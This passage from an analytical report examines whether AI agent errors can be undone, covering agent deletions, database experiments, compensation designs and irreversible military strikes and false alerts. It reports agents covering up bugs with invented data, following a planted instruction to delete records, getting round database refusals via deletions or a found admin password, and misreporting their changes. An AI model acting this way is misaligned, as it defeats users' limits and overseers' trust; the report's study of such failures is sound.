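Deletions are also a poor guide to errors that nobody notices. Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with invented data and reports and had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Wang and colleagues classify 152 of their 695 incidents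 as errors that went unnoticed until they had affected later actions or other people. A backup is of little use until someone notices the error, and by then routine deletion of old backups may have removed the last good copy.

### Errors that nobody undid

Some agents destroyed the usual means of recovering data along with the data itself. A user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, and it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. The files were on a personal drive, and attempts to recover them largely failed. PocketOS also lost its backups along with its database, but the company storing its data kept another copy.

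Hapuarachchi describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to set up a new project. A software installation got stuck, the user clicked "allow always", and the agent then ran a command on the user's home folders that deletes files without moving them to a recycle bin. Vanlightly describes a separate event in which the same tool deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was trying it out.

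Undo functions can themselves do damage. Aider, another coding agent, has a command for undoing its last edit, and one user who ran it lost uncommitted work of their own along with the bad edit. A user of the agent Kilo Code found that the revert function undid the main agent's changes but left those of the sub-agents it had launched. Hapuarachchi notes that these functions worked as designed. They restored the state the software had recorded, which was not the state the user wanted.

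Stopping an agent late also leaves a loss. Wang and colleagues report that the agent in Scharre's example of the Meta safety researcher had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process.

Other errors harm people who had nothing to do with the agent. One agent, while exploring what a booking system would let it do, removed another member from a waitlist. When its user asked it to reverse this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place. Staff at the venue might have managed it, but whoever had taken the place would then have had to give it up. At the software company Cursor, a support agent that signed its replies "Sam" told customers that a login fault was the result of a policy that did not exist. Customers complained in public and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. The company could correct the statement,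 but that would not by itself bring back the customers who had left.

Backups can't recover information or money that has already left a system. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, someone got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. In another, an attacker reached the control panel of a trading agent and used deceptive prompts to move about $106,200 in cryptocurrency out of a wallet. Both cases involved an adversary. Neither firm lost the ability to restore its own records, but someone else now had the customer data or the money.

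### What the counts measure

Single cases cannot give a rate, and the available counts each measure something different. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to a broad sample of ordinary use. Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or sending a message) from customers who build on the company's models, and had Claude, Anthropic's own model, classify each one. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

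Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent is compatible with Waghmare and Sufi's much higher one, 115 irreversible tools out of 536, because they counted tools on a list and Anthropic counted how often agents used them. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sampled calls, and a coding agent may read and edit files many times for every message it sends. Even a small share of irreversible calls can add up over a long job. If each call had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. Such calls probably cluster in certain jobs, so the true share of jobs is likely to be lower, but it would still be far above 0.8 per cent.

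A deeper problem with the classification is that Claude saw each call with its context but not the customer's wider system. Whether a deletion is reversible depends largely on whether a copy exists elsewhere, and at PocketOS even the founder did not know whether one did. The researchers list other limits: the sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, over-represents jobs with many steps, and includes some security tests that only look like real actions. Most importantly here, the 0.8 per cent figure is a share of actions, not errors. The irreversible share of errors is higher if agents make mistakes more often when they send messages than when they edit files, and may be lower if people check messages more carefully.

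In Anthropic's data, new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by their 750th session this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. The researchers interpret this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which they consider potentially effective oversight. It suits errors that build up over minutes, but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a later change for several subscription plans, under which a classifier checks each call and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Software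 then decides what counts as irreversible, and it may have as little information about hidden copies as Claude had in the study.

Wang and colleagues studied harmful incidents rather than ordinary use. They searched two public incident repositories, screened 950 candidates against the original reports and kept 695 in which an agent's failure had harmed someone who used or encountered the agent. They assigned each incident to one or more of twelve kinds of failure. They classed 42 incidents, or 6 per cent, as "no effective repair", meaning that the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or obtain a meaningful remedy.

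The other 94 per cent of incidents were not necessarily repaired. The category includes only incidents whose sources describe a failed repair, and many news reports appear before anyone knows how the repair turned out. Some irreversible harms also serve as examples of other categories. The inbox deletion illustrates a failed attempt to stop an agent, and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which is driver assistance and not a language-model agent, illustrates overreliance. The 42 incidents are therefore better read as a minimum. They include 20 of the 242 in which the agent acted largely on its own (8 per cent) and 22 of the 453 in which a person took part at each step (5 per cent). Wang and colleagues draw no inference from such differences, because the repositories contain only what became public. In their reading, the thing that needed repair changed with autonomy. At low autonomy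 it was usually a statement, such as a false accusation that kept reappearing in a chatbot's answers, while at high autonomy it was an action, which people could reverse only if it had left intact what they needed to reverse it.

Hapuarachchi looked for evidence that recovery tools work outside the laboratory. He examined 38 products for running agents and, separately, 12 research prototypes, searching for reports of an identifiable person using a recovery tool during real work. Of the 128 reports he found, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, while 10 are unclear. Resuming from a saved checkpoint fully succeeded in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15. Logs of the agent's actions had better results, with full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and outright failure in none, because they let people diagnose and repair the damage.

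Excluding the unclear reports, people recovered something in 73 of 118 cases (62 per cent) and everything in 16 per cent. These are not success rates, because in 98 of the 128 cases the only evidence is complaints on GitHub, where developers report faults, and people seldom file a complaint to say that undo worked. Each of the 128 reports is the outcome Hapuarachchi recorded for one pairing of a product with a kind of recovery tool, so a product whose undo function had worked for thousands of people and failed for one could still count as a failure. Two language models did the initial coding and agreed on the strength of evidence in 298 of 400 comparisons. Hapuarachchi then checked the final labels himself.

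Hapuarachchi's finding on compensation depends less on who complains. None of the 38 products offered a way to make up for an effect that an agent had caused in an outside system, such as a payment or a booking, so if an agent books the wrong flight, its user currently has to arrange the refund. Two products had something similar, but only for cleaning up the software's own records after a failed step. Hapuarachchi co-wrote one of the research systems that provide compensation, so he has some interest in showing that products lack it, but anyone can check the finding against the products' documentation.

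Built-in undo functions have a poor record because, as Hapuarachchi found, they belong to the agent's own software and often record only part of what the agent changes. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS recovered because AWS and Railway held complete copies of their databases, made for other reasons and kept where the agent's credentials could not remove them. Replit's rollback is the one famous success that came from a function of the agent platform itself.

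### What remains of the premise

Incident collections cannot show how often people undo agent errors, because they contain only a selected sample of those errors. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events, including 92 failures in which no attacker took part. Somebody suffered real harm in 87 of those 92. This 95 per cent share does not apply to agent failures in general, because people usually have no reason to write about harmless ones. Kumar and colleagues warn that the catalogue cannot support estimates of failure rates.

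The public record probably leaves out both quick recoveries and permanent losses. Developers who reverse an agent's bad edit in a few seconds do not publish an account of it, though this may be the most common kind of recovery. Few people who lose a folder of documents have an audience to tell, and a company has little reason to announce that its agent permanently lost customer records. Publicity may also have helped some of the recoveries. Crane appealed publicly to Railway's chief executive, whereas the science education business asked on a support forum. The forum reply gives a convincing technical reason for the different outcomes, but a provider under public scrutiny has a strong incentive to search its archives thoroughly.

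The unrecovered share matters because a few permanent losses can account for most of the average loss. In the invented example from the opening section, a restored database error caused a loss of 320 units and a wrong strike caused a loss of 10,300, so the strike error was about 32 times as harmful. Suppose one database error in ten is never undone and causes a loss of 3,000 units. The average civilian loss becomes 0.9 × 320 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 588 units, with more than half coming from the unrecovered errors, and the strike error is only about 18 times as harmful. The gap is still large, but calculating it from the famous recoveries alone overstates it.

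The best-known civilian cases support only a narrow claim about recovery. When an agent deleted hosted data or a hosted service, and someone still had a copy or a way to rebuild it, people usually restored it within one to three days, though those who depended on it suffered some disruption or loss. The evidence does not show whether most civilian agent errors were undone, but some were permanent, including deleted personal files, exposed records and harm to strangers. These cases weaken the view that civilian errors are reversible and military ones are not, and strengthen the case for comparing kinds of action instead. The agents contributed little to the successful recoveries, and in two of the three database cases the owner learned only after the deletion that a usable copy existed.

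## What decides whether the same mistake can be undone

PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and Replit's user recovered their data from copies that the agents had not destroyed. Those incidents involved different agents, owners and systems, so they cannot show how much recovery depended on the agents' surroundings. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested this by repeating the same mistakes on different database engines, the programs that store data and run commands on it. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data and made the mistakes first with scripts, then with live agents.

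### The same mistakes on different databases

Kaya and colleagues took the 22 mistakes in the scripts from real incidents, an earlier benchmark and their own list of hazards. One dropped a table, deleting it and its contents. Others deleted every row, or ran a cleanup meant for test data on live data. The researchers marked every fiftieth record as protected, ran each mistake on four engines and tried to recover the data with each engine's own tools. They then counted the mistakes that left protected records missing or altered.

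| Engine | Applicable mistakes that caused permanent loss without preparation | The same with the vendor's minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| MySQL and MariaDB, each | 18 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Without preparation, the four engines gave different results for only one mistake. A script opened a transaction (a group of changes that the database can still cancel together), dropped the orders table and then cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB make a drop final at once, so cancelling had no effect.

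The minimum backup undid every loss of protected records. It consisted of a copy made with the vendor's documented tools and, on every engine but SQLite, a log of later changes. Kaya and colleagues treat this result as a check that the backup recipes work. They made the copy just after loading the data, and nobody changed anything before the mistake, so the result does not predict how often a busy company would recover in full. One mistake also created a new account with full powers, which the count of records does not include. On MySQL and MariaDB, that account survived the restoration.

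In the second part, six small open-weight models, which anyone can download, acted as agents on nine engines in 9,468 trials. The tasks sounded routine but contained a hazard. In one, the user says the disk is 95 per cent full and asks the agent to free space. In another, the agent must summarise customer support notes, one of which contains an instruction for automated assistants to delete all cancelled orders. The main comparison covers four of the models, with 432 trials per engine. Nobody had set up backups, and the agents had the access that each engine's quickstart guide provides, usually full administrator rights.

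| Engine | Trials with protected records lost at first | Still lost after recovery | Original records still lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 11.3% | 3.2% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% |
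| SQLite | 15.5% | 15.5% | about 6% |

Agents destroyed protected records about equally often on Cassandra (62 trials) and PostgreSQL (59 trials). All 62 losses on Cassandra were reversible, because by default it saves a snapshot before anyone drops or empties a table, but none of the 59 on PostgreSQL were. ClickHouse falls in between, because it keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds but can't recover an emptied one.

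The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine. In the same default setting, permanent loss ranged from 3.0 to 16.8 per cent across the four models and from 0 to 15.5 per cent across the nine engines. Choosing a better model can therefore prevent a good share of the loss, but no model eliminated it. Larger models were not clearly safer. In a smaller comparison, a model with 4 billion parameters lost records in 12.0 per cent of trials and one with 35 billion in 12.7 per cent.

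Several features of the experiment affect these percentages. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table and the originals survived, so the last column is lower. Most of these trials came from a task that told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the backup wasn't on it. MySQL normally keeps a log of changes that can help rebuild lost data, but Kaya and colleagues loaded the data with the log switched off and cleared the log before each trial. On Valkey, they put the live data where every connection starts, so 23 of the 57 losses there came from commands that the agents meant for test data.

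Cassandra's zero also needs caution, because Cassandra takes no snapshot before an agent changes or deletes individual rows. Its single permanent loss, in a run with restricted permissions, came from such a change. Kaya and colleagues added the recovery test after seeing their first results, and ran it seconds after each mistake. The timing matters most for ClickHouse, where a drop would have been permanent if people had noticed it only after ten minutes. The models were small, compressed versions running on one laptop, and each engine's 432 trials repeated only 36 task wordings, so the true rates could be well above or below the measured ones. Better models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but PostgreSQL would still take no snapshot before them.

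Waghmare and Sufi found the same dependence in a much smaller action, closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft. When they reopened the tab, text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor with formatting buttons didn't come back in any of them. They used different automation methods for different browsers, so the browser may not be the whole cause, but a rule that gives "close tab" one fixed degree of reversibility would be wrong in some cases.

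### Restricting the agent and trusting its account

Kaya and colleagues also ran the trials with the limited permissions that vendors recommend. On Valkey and Kafka, these permissions excluded the destructive command, and permanent loss of original records fell to zero. On PostgreSQL, it stayed at 21 of 432 trials because the agents could still delete rows, which most applications need to do. More than half of those losses came from the planted note. On the SQL engines, agents that read the note followed it in 35 to 48 per cent of trials.

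Some agents also worked around refusals. When the database blocked them from emptying or dropping a table to free space, they deleted rows from it instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Kaya and colleagues had left an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. Agents saw it in 106 trials and used it in 24, mostly to make a change the user had requested but the database had blocked. An agent can therefore reach a password-protected backup if it can read the password, even when its own permissions don't allow access.

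People need to know what the agent did before they can repair the damage. In 149 of 739 damaging trials (20 per cent), the agent left no usable account, usually because it had run out of turns before it could report. Of the 616 reports that agents did write, 26 missed or denied the change. Both figures are minimums, because nobody reread the reports that had passed an automatic check. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to compare the database before and after the agent's work. This detects damage sooner without depending on the agent, but it only works if somebody recorded the earlier state.

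### How an old copy can destroy new work

Having a copy is not enough to undo a mistake if other people have kept working. The text in the following example is invented, but the steps follow the file tests that Waghmare and Sufi ran.

1. A shared file has two paragraphs, "Delivery on Tuesday" and "Contact: Ana". Software saves a copy before the agent edits it.
2. The agent wrongly changes Tuesday to Thursday.
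3. A colleague, unaware of the error, changes Ana to Ben. The file now has Thursday and Ben.
4. Somebody notices the wrong day and asks the software to undo the agent's edit.

The simplest method restores the saved copy. The file then has Tuesday and Ana, which removes both the agent's error and the colleague's correction. A more cautious method restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. Here the colleague has, so the software changes nothing and leaves the decision to a person.

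A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the present file. The difference between the saved copy and the agent's version is the agent's edit, and the difference between the agent's version and the present file is the colleague's. The two edits are in different paragraphs, so the software can reverse one and keep the other, and the resulting file has Tuesday and Ben. If the colleague had instead changed "Thursday" to "Thursday before noon", the edits would overlap. The three versions don't show whether the colleague had checked the day or only added the hour, so the software would leave the file unchanged.

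| Method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Put the saved copy back | Colleague's work lost, 4 of 4 | Colleague's work lost, 4 of 4 |
| Restore only an untouched file | Left for a person, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 |
| Three-way merge | Error removed and colleague's work kept, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 |

The four test files differed only in their characters and line endings, and the edits came one after another. The counts therefore show how each method behaves, but not how often overlaps occur in real offices.

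Other tools failed in similar ways. In Git, the version-control tool, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent save a change and a colleague save another on top. The usual command for undoing the last change then removed the colleague's and left the agent's. In a database, they had an agent create a table and a colleague add a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted, but also deleted the colleague's row. That result satisfies planning theory's test of reversibility, π(*a*(*s*)) = *s*, which assumes that nothing else happens between the action and its reversal. That assumption becomes less safe the longer an error goes unnoticed.

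### Compensation in long workflows

Database researchers met this problem decades before there were AI agents. A long job, such as booking every part of a trip, cannot lock the airline's records for hours while a customer decides, so other customers' bookings mix with its steps. The remedy in Garcia-Molina and Salem's *SAGAS* (1987) pairs each step T with a compensating step C, and the system guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps run, or the job stops after some step Tⱼ and the compensations run backwards:

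T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then fails to find a car, it cancels the hotel first and the flight second.

Garcia-Molina and Salem used airline seats to explain why a compensating step must not simply write back the old value. If 41 passengers hold seats, the agent books one more, and three other people then book theirs, the count is 45. Writing back 41 would erase the three later bookings from the count, while subtracting one gives the correct 44. They therefore say that compensation undoes a step "from a semantic point of view" and need not return the database to its earlier state.

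Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the pattern to teams of language-model agents. The system records each agent's inputs, outputs and reasons, and keeps a graph of which steps depend on which. When a flight falls through, it uses the graph to find the hotel and train bookings that no longer make sense, and runs their cancellations in reverse order. Separate agents with a narrow view of the task check the work, because Chang and Geng distrust a model's ability to check itself. But in their definition they promise a "coherently compensated return to the original state", which is a stronger guarantee than the 1987 paper's and one the system can't meet if the hotel keeps a cancellation fee.

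*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on model prompts to find the inputs that a compensating call needs. An agent that booked the wrong room could therefore also cancel the wrong booking. Fixed code could pass on the booking number more reliably, but only for tools whose compensation someone had written in advance. Hapuarachchi found no shipped products that compensated for effects in outside systems.

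*POLAR* checks whether an agent's actions can be reversed before the agent takes them. People first write down, for each tool, what would reverse it. *POLAR* then assembles a reversing sequence and scores each step. An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the entry, and a compensating step scores *w* × (1 − loss). A step with an effect outside the system scores zero. The score for the whole sequence is that of its lowest-scoring step. In an invented example, a cancellation with *w* = 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855, which passes the threshold of 0.80. If the plan also sends the passenger a message, the score drops to zero and *POLAR* blocks the plan.

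Kang, Cho and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting, mainly for weaker models on airline tasks. In the shop it often fell, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213, and the calls POLAR blocked most often there were returns and exchanges, which customers may have been entitled to request. On the airline tasks, a stripped-down version that refused almost every change did as well as the full one (a gain of 0.087 against 0.080, each measured against its own baseline), so the search for an inverse may have added nothing to plain refusal. POLAR also never runs the reversing sequence, so a high POLAR score only predicts that recovery would work.

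### Why no call undoes an effect on an outsider

An inverse call can only change what a system records and lets the caller change, so it can't remove a message from a reader's memory. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) contrasts deleting a draft, which can restore the earlier state, with deleting the record of a message that someone has already received. Some outside parties can reverse an effect, as when a shop refunds a payment, but the agent can only request the reversal.

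In *The Transaction Concept*, Jim Gray (1981), who did much of the founding work on database transactions, separated operations that a system must be able to undo from "real" actions that nobody can undo, giving cash dispensers and aeroplane wings as examples. He compared a database's log to the string that let Theseus retrace his steps through the Labyrinth but did not bring the Minotaur back to life.

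Gray later applied the idea to weapons. In The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), he said that the way to abort a missile launch is to destroy the missile, and that once effects leak out of a system, whatever compensates for them must also lie outside the computer's world. Destroying the missile works only before impact. Lindsay, a former colleague, joked in the 2008 tribute *Jim Gray at IBM* that what remains after a missile has been fired is to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". Software can correct the inventory record, but it can't make anyone accept the apology.

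Outside systems also make it harder to know what needs undoing. An agent that sends a payment and gets an error message cannot assume the payment failed, because the error may have occurred after the money moved. The agent may pay twice if it tries again, or refund a payment that never happened if it arranges a refund. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* treats the outside service's interface as fixed, since the agent's owner cannot make that service keep the records that would show whether the payment went through.

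Designers can still intervene before an action takes effect. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's irreversible effects until it can check the whole task, so an email written at the third step of a ten-step task is not sent until the tenth has been checked. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for, and requires explicit authorisation for those that cannot. It adds that when several agents act at once, reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

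### What the rescues required, and where armed forces have it

The recoveries by AWS and Railway were possible because the agent could not reach the surviving copy and the company that held it was willing to hand it over.

Military records can meet both conditions. A personnel office can keep copies under credentials that its agents don't have, and a commander can order the administrators to help, which PocketOS's founder could not do with Railway. If a contractor or an ally runs the system, the unit cannot order the administrators to help either. Effects on an opponent never meet the second condition. If an agent reveals a plan, only the opponent could give up the knowledge, and the opponent gains from keeping it.

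The file tests also apply to military records, though even there the stakes are higher. Suppose that at eight in the morning an agent wrongly changes the coordinates of a school on a no-strike list, the list of places that forces must not attack. At ten an officer adds a hospital. At noon somebody notices the error and restores the copy from before it, which corrects the school but deletes the hospital. A merge would correct the school and keep the hospital. If the officer had also edited the school's entry, the merge would stop until a person resolved the conflict, and the entry would stay wrong in the meantime.

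## Military errors that cannot be undone: strikes, messages and exposed operations

Planners can correct a wrong entry in a target list until a crew fires on the target. They can withdraw a false message without harm until a reader believes it. The owner of a secret loses it once an opponent learns it, and may never find out when that happened.

### Strikes

Software played a part in each of the three strikes below, but none is an established error by a language-model agent, so they are analogies. In each case people had some time to catch the error before launch, but the amount varied widely.

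| | What the software did | Time in which a correction would have saved everyone | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | The Aegis combat system supplied the airliner's true altitude, which the crew misreported | About 4 minutes | 290 |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | The Patriot air-defence system took the aircraft for a missile and recommended firing | About 1 minute | 2 |
| Minab school, 2026 | Maven reportedly recommended the site while the main database still listed it as military | Years | More than 150 |

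On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 and killed everyone on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks and classifies aircraft and can automate the steps up to firing. According to *Machine Failing*, a Texas National Security Review article on how software contributes to military accidents, Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

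Captain Kristen Dotterway later reconstructed one way the crew of the Vincennes could have come to think the airliner was descending. Aegis had labelled the airliner as track 4474, then automatically changed the label to 4131, a number that another American ship had entered. When somebody on the Vincennes asked for an update on 4474, the computer had already given that number to a US Navy plane that was descending to land on an aircraft carrier. Another explanation is that someone read the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude. The display did not show rate of climb, although an engineer on the project had argued that it should, so controllers had to compare altitude readings from different moments during a fight. In either case, a second look at the right track would have corrected the mistake, but the missiles needed only about twenty seconds after launch to reach the airliner.

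Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the shootdown. The United States expressed deep regret without admitting legal liability. It agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. The governments, not the families, agreed on these rates, which reflect lost income more than lost lives. The payment compensated the families but could not bring back the victims, so a diplomat could consider the matter closed while a widow considered it irreversible.

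Many Iranians, including senior leaders, never accepted that the crew had acted by mistake. Some historians think that fear of the United States openly joining the Iran-Iraq war helped persuade Iran to accept a ceasefire later that month, though Iran had other strong reasons to stop fighting.

The Tornado's crew died on the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the operators fired in what they thought was self-defence. According to Brookings, the operators lacked two things that might have corrected them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft also failed, either because the Tornado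 did not send it or because the battery could not receive it. According to *Machine Failing*, this weakness in identification had already appeared in training exercises, and a Defense Science Board task force was "puzzled" that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it.

The Army changed its rules only after the two airmen had died. Relations between pilots and Patriot crews had also suffered, and correcting a setting can't restore a pilot's trust. Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Pilots had feared these radars before the war because they so often locked on to friendly aircraft, so the F-16 pilot may have fired for reasons unrelated to the Tornado.

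At Minab, the correct information had existed for years. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises what officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound, but walls and separate entrances had since divided it from the base, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. Some intelligence analysts noticed these changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, also describes a missed note that identified the building as a school.

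The inquiry's officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. They described a cascade of preventable failures, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people rather than AI. Human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite photographs.

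These accounts can be partly reconciled. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Maven could have done so and still worked as its makers intended, because the record it drew on was wrong. People may also have trusted the result more because software had processed it. The dispute matters for prevention, since better records would address the faulty data and slower, more sceptical review would address excessive trust, but it doesn't affect what anyone could undo afterwards.

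The role of language models is even less certain. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know in June what role, if any, Claude had played. heise online concludes in *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

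Even the number of dead remains uncertain, though every total exceeds 150. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 civilians dead, including 120 children, while Bloomberg reports at least 123 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives a total of over 170. Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT.

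The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. Investigators sent them in April to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. KEYT reported that, according to an official, the military then needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame. Within two weeks of the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) had called for reform and accountability.

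The American government can still issue an acknowledgement, publish findings and pay the families. Under the loss model's convention for irreversible actions, restoration at Minab had therefore run for nine months without finishing. The Iran Air settlement suggests that it could take years more, and the United States and Iran were no longer fighting when they reached that settlement.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts favour automatic comparison with public maps, which could plausibly have flagged the school. But Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the errors he had studied often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI that copies existing practice can speed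 them up. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards.

### Messages

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. According to an inquiry published that April by the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had begun an unannounced drill at the change of shift by playing a recorded message. The recording included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer, who later said they had believed the attack was real, chose the live alert from a menu and clicked to confirm it. No AI was involved, but an agent with access to an alert system could make the same choice.

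| Time | What officials did | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 | An officer sends the alert | People start looking for shelter |
| About 8:10 | The agency confirms with the military that there is no missile | Officials know, but the public does not |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert | The system stops repeating it, but phones that received it still show it |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media | People who check those accounts learn the truth |
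| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction through the alert system | The correction reaches phones and broadcasts the way the warning did |

Detecting the error took about three minutes, and issuing the correction took another 35. The FCC found that the agency had not planned for a false alert. It had no retraction message ready, and staff spent time deciding which type of message to send and consulting the federal emergency agency. A prepared template might have cut the delay to about five minutes and spared many people half an hour of fear, but by 8:12 many had already made farewell calls or abandoned their cars.

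The correction also could not undo the warning's effect on the public. Murthy and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (2019) studied Twitter posts from the 38 minutes before the correction and the 38 minutes after it. Before it, people mostly tried to make sense of the warning, passed it on and asked whether it was real. After it, new themes appeared, including mistrust of the authorities and complaints that nobody had known what to do. Twitter users are not representative of Hawaii's residents, and the study does not show how long the mistrust lasted. But a retraction can't restore lost trust in missile warnings, and people who hesitate at the next one may be in real danger.

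Johnson and Seifert (1994) measured a related effect in the laboratory. They had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later correction said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the cylinders to explain the smoke or the explosions, because the correction had left their story without a cause. Readers relied on the false detail less when the correction also supplied another cause, such as arson. A useful retraction therefore has to explain what actually happened, which takes longer to establish than the fact that the first message was false.

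To see how these losses add up, suppose an agent wrongly tells 1,000 people on and around a base that an attack has contaminated their water supply.

1. Before the correction goes out, 300 of them have acted, by dumping their water or driving away.
2. Of the other 700, 10 per cent, or 70 people, never see the correction.
3. Of the 630 who do see it, 10 per cent, or 63 people, do not believe it.

Even though the sender corrected the false message in full, 433 people have acted on it or still will. Sending the correction sooner reduces the 300 who act before it arrives, and using the same channels as the original message reduces the 70 it never reaches. The remaining 63 receive the correction but don't believe it. Their number depends on how far people trust the sender, and the error has damaged that trust.

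An opponent has still more reason to disbelieve a retraction. If an agent sent a false ultimatum to a foreign navy and an officer withdrew it ten minutes later, the foreign commander would have to decide which message was the mistake. Both came from the same sender, and a sender planning a surprise attack would also send a reassuring message. Iran's reaction to the American explanation for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 shows that a government may reject even a true account of an accident.

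Militaries have corrected false messages before anyone acted irreversibly. In 1979 data from a training tape entered the live computers that warned the United States of missile attacks, and they reported a massive Soviet strike. *Machine Failing* notes that the United States began steps towards retaliation before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. The Americans corrected the error within minutes, but they could not stop Moscow from learning that it had set their forces in motion. Within a week the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to President Carter to complain about the danger.

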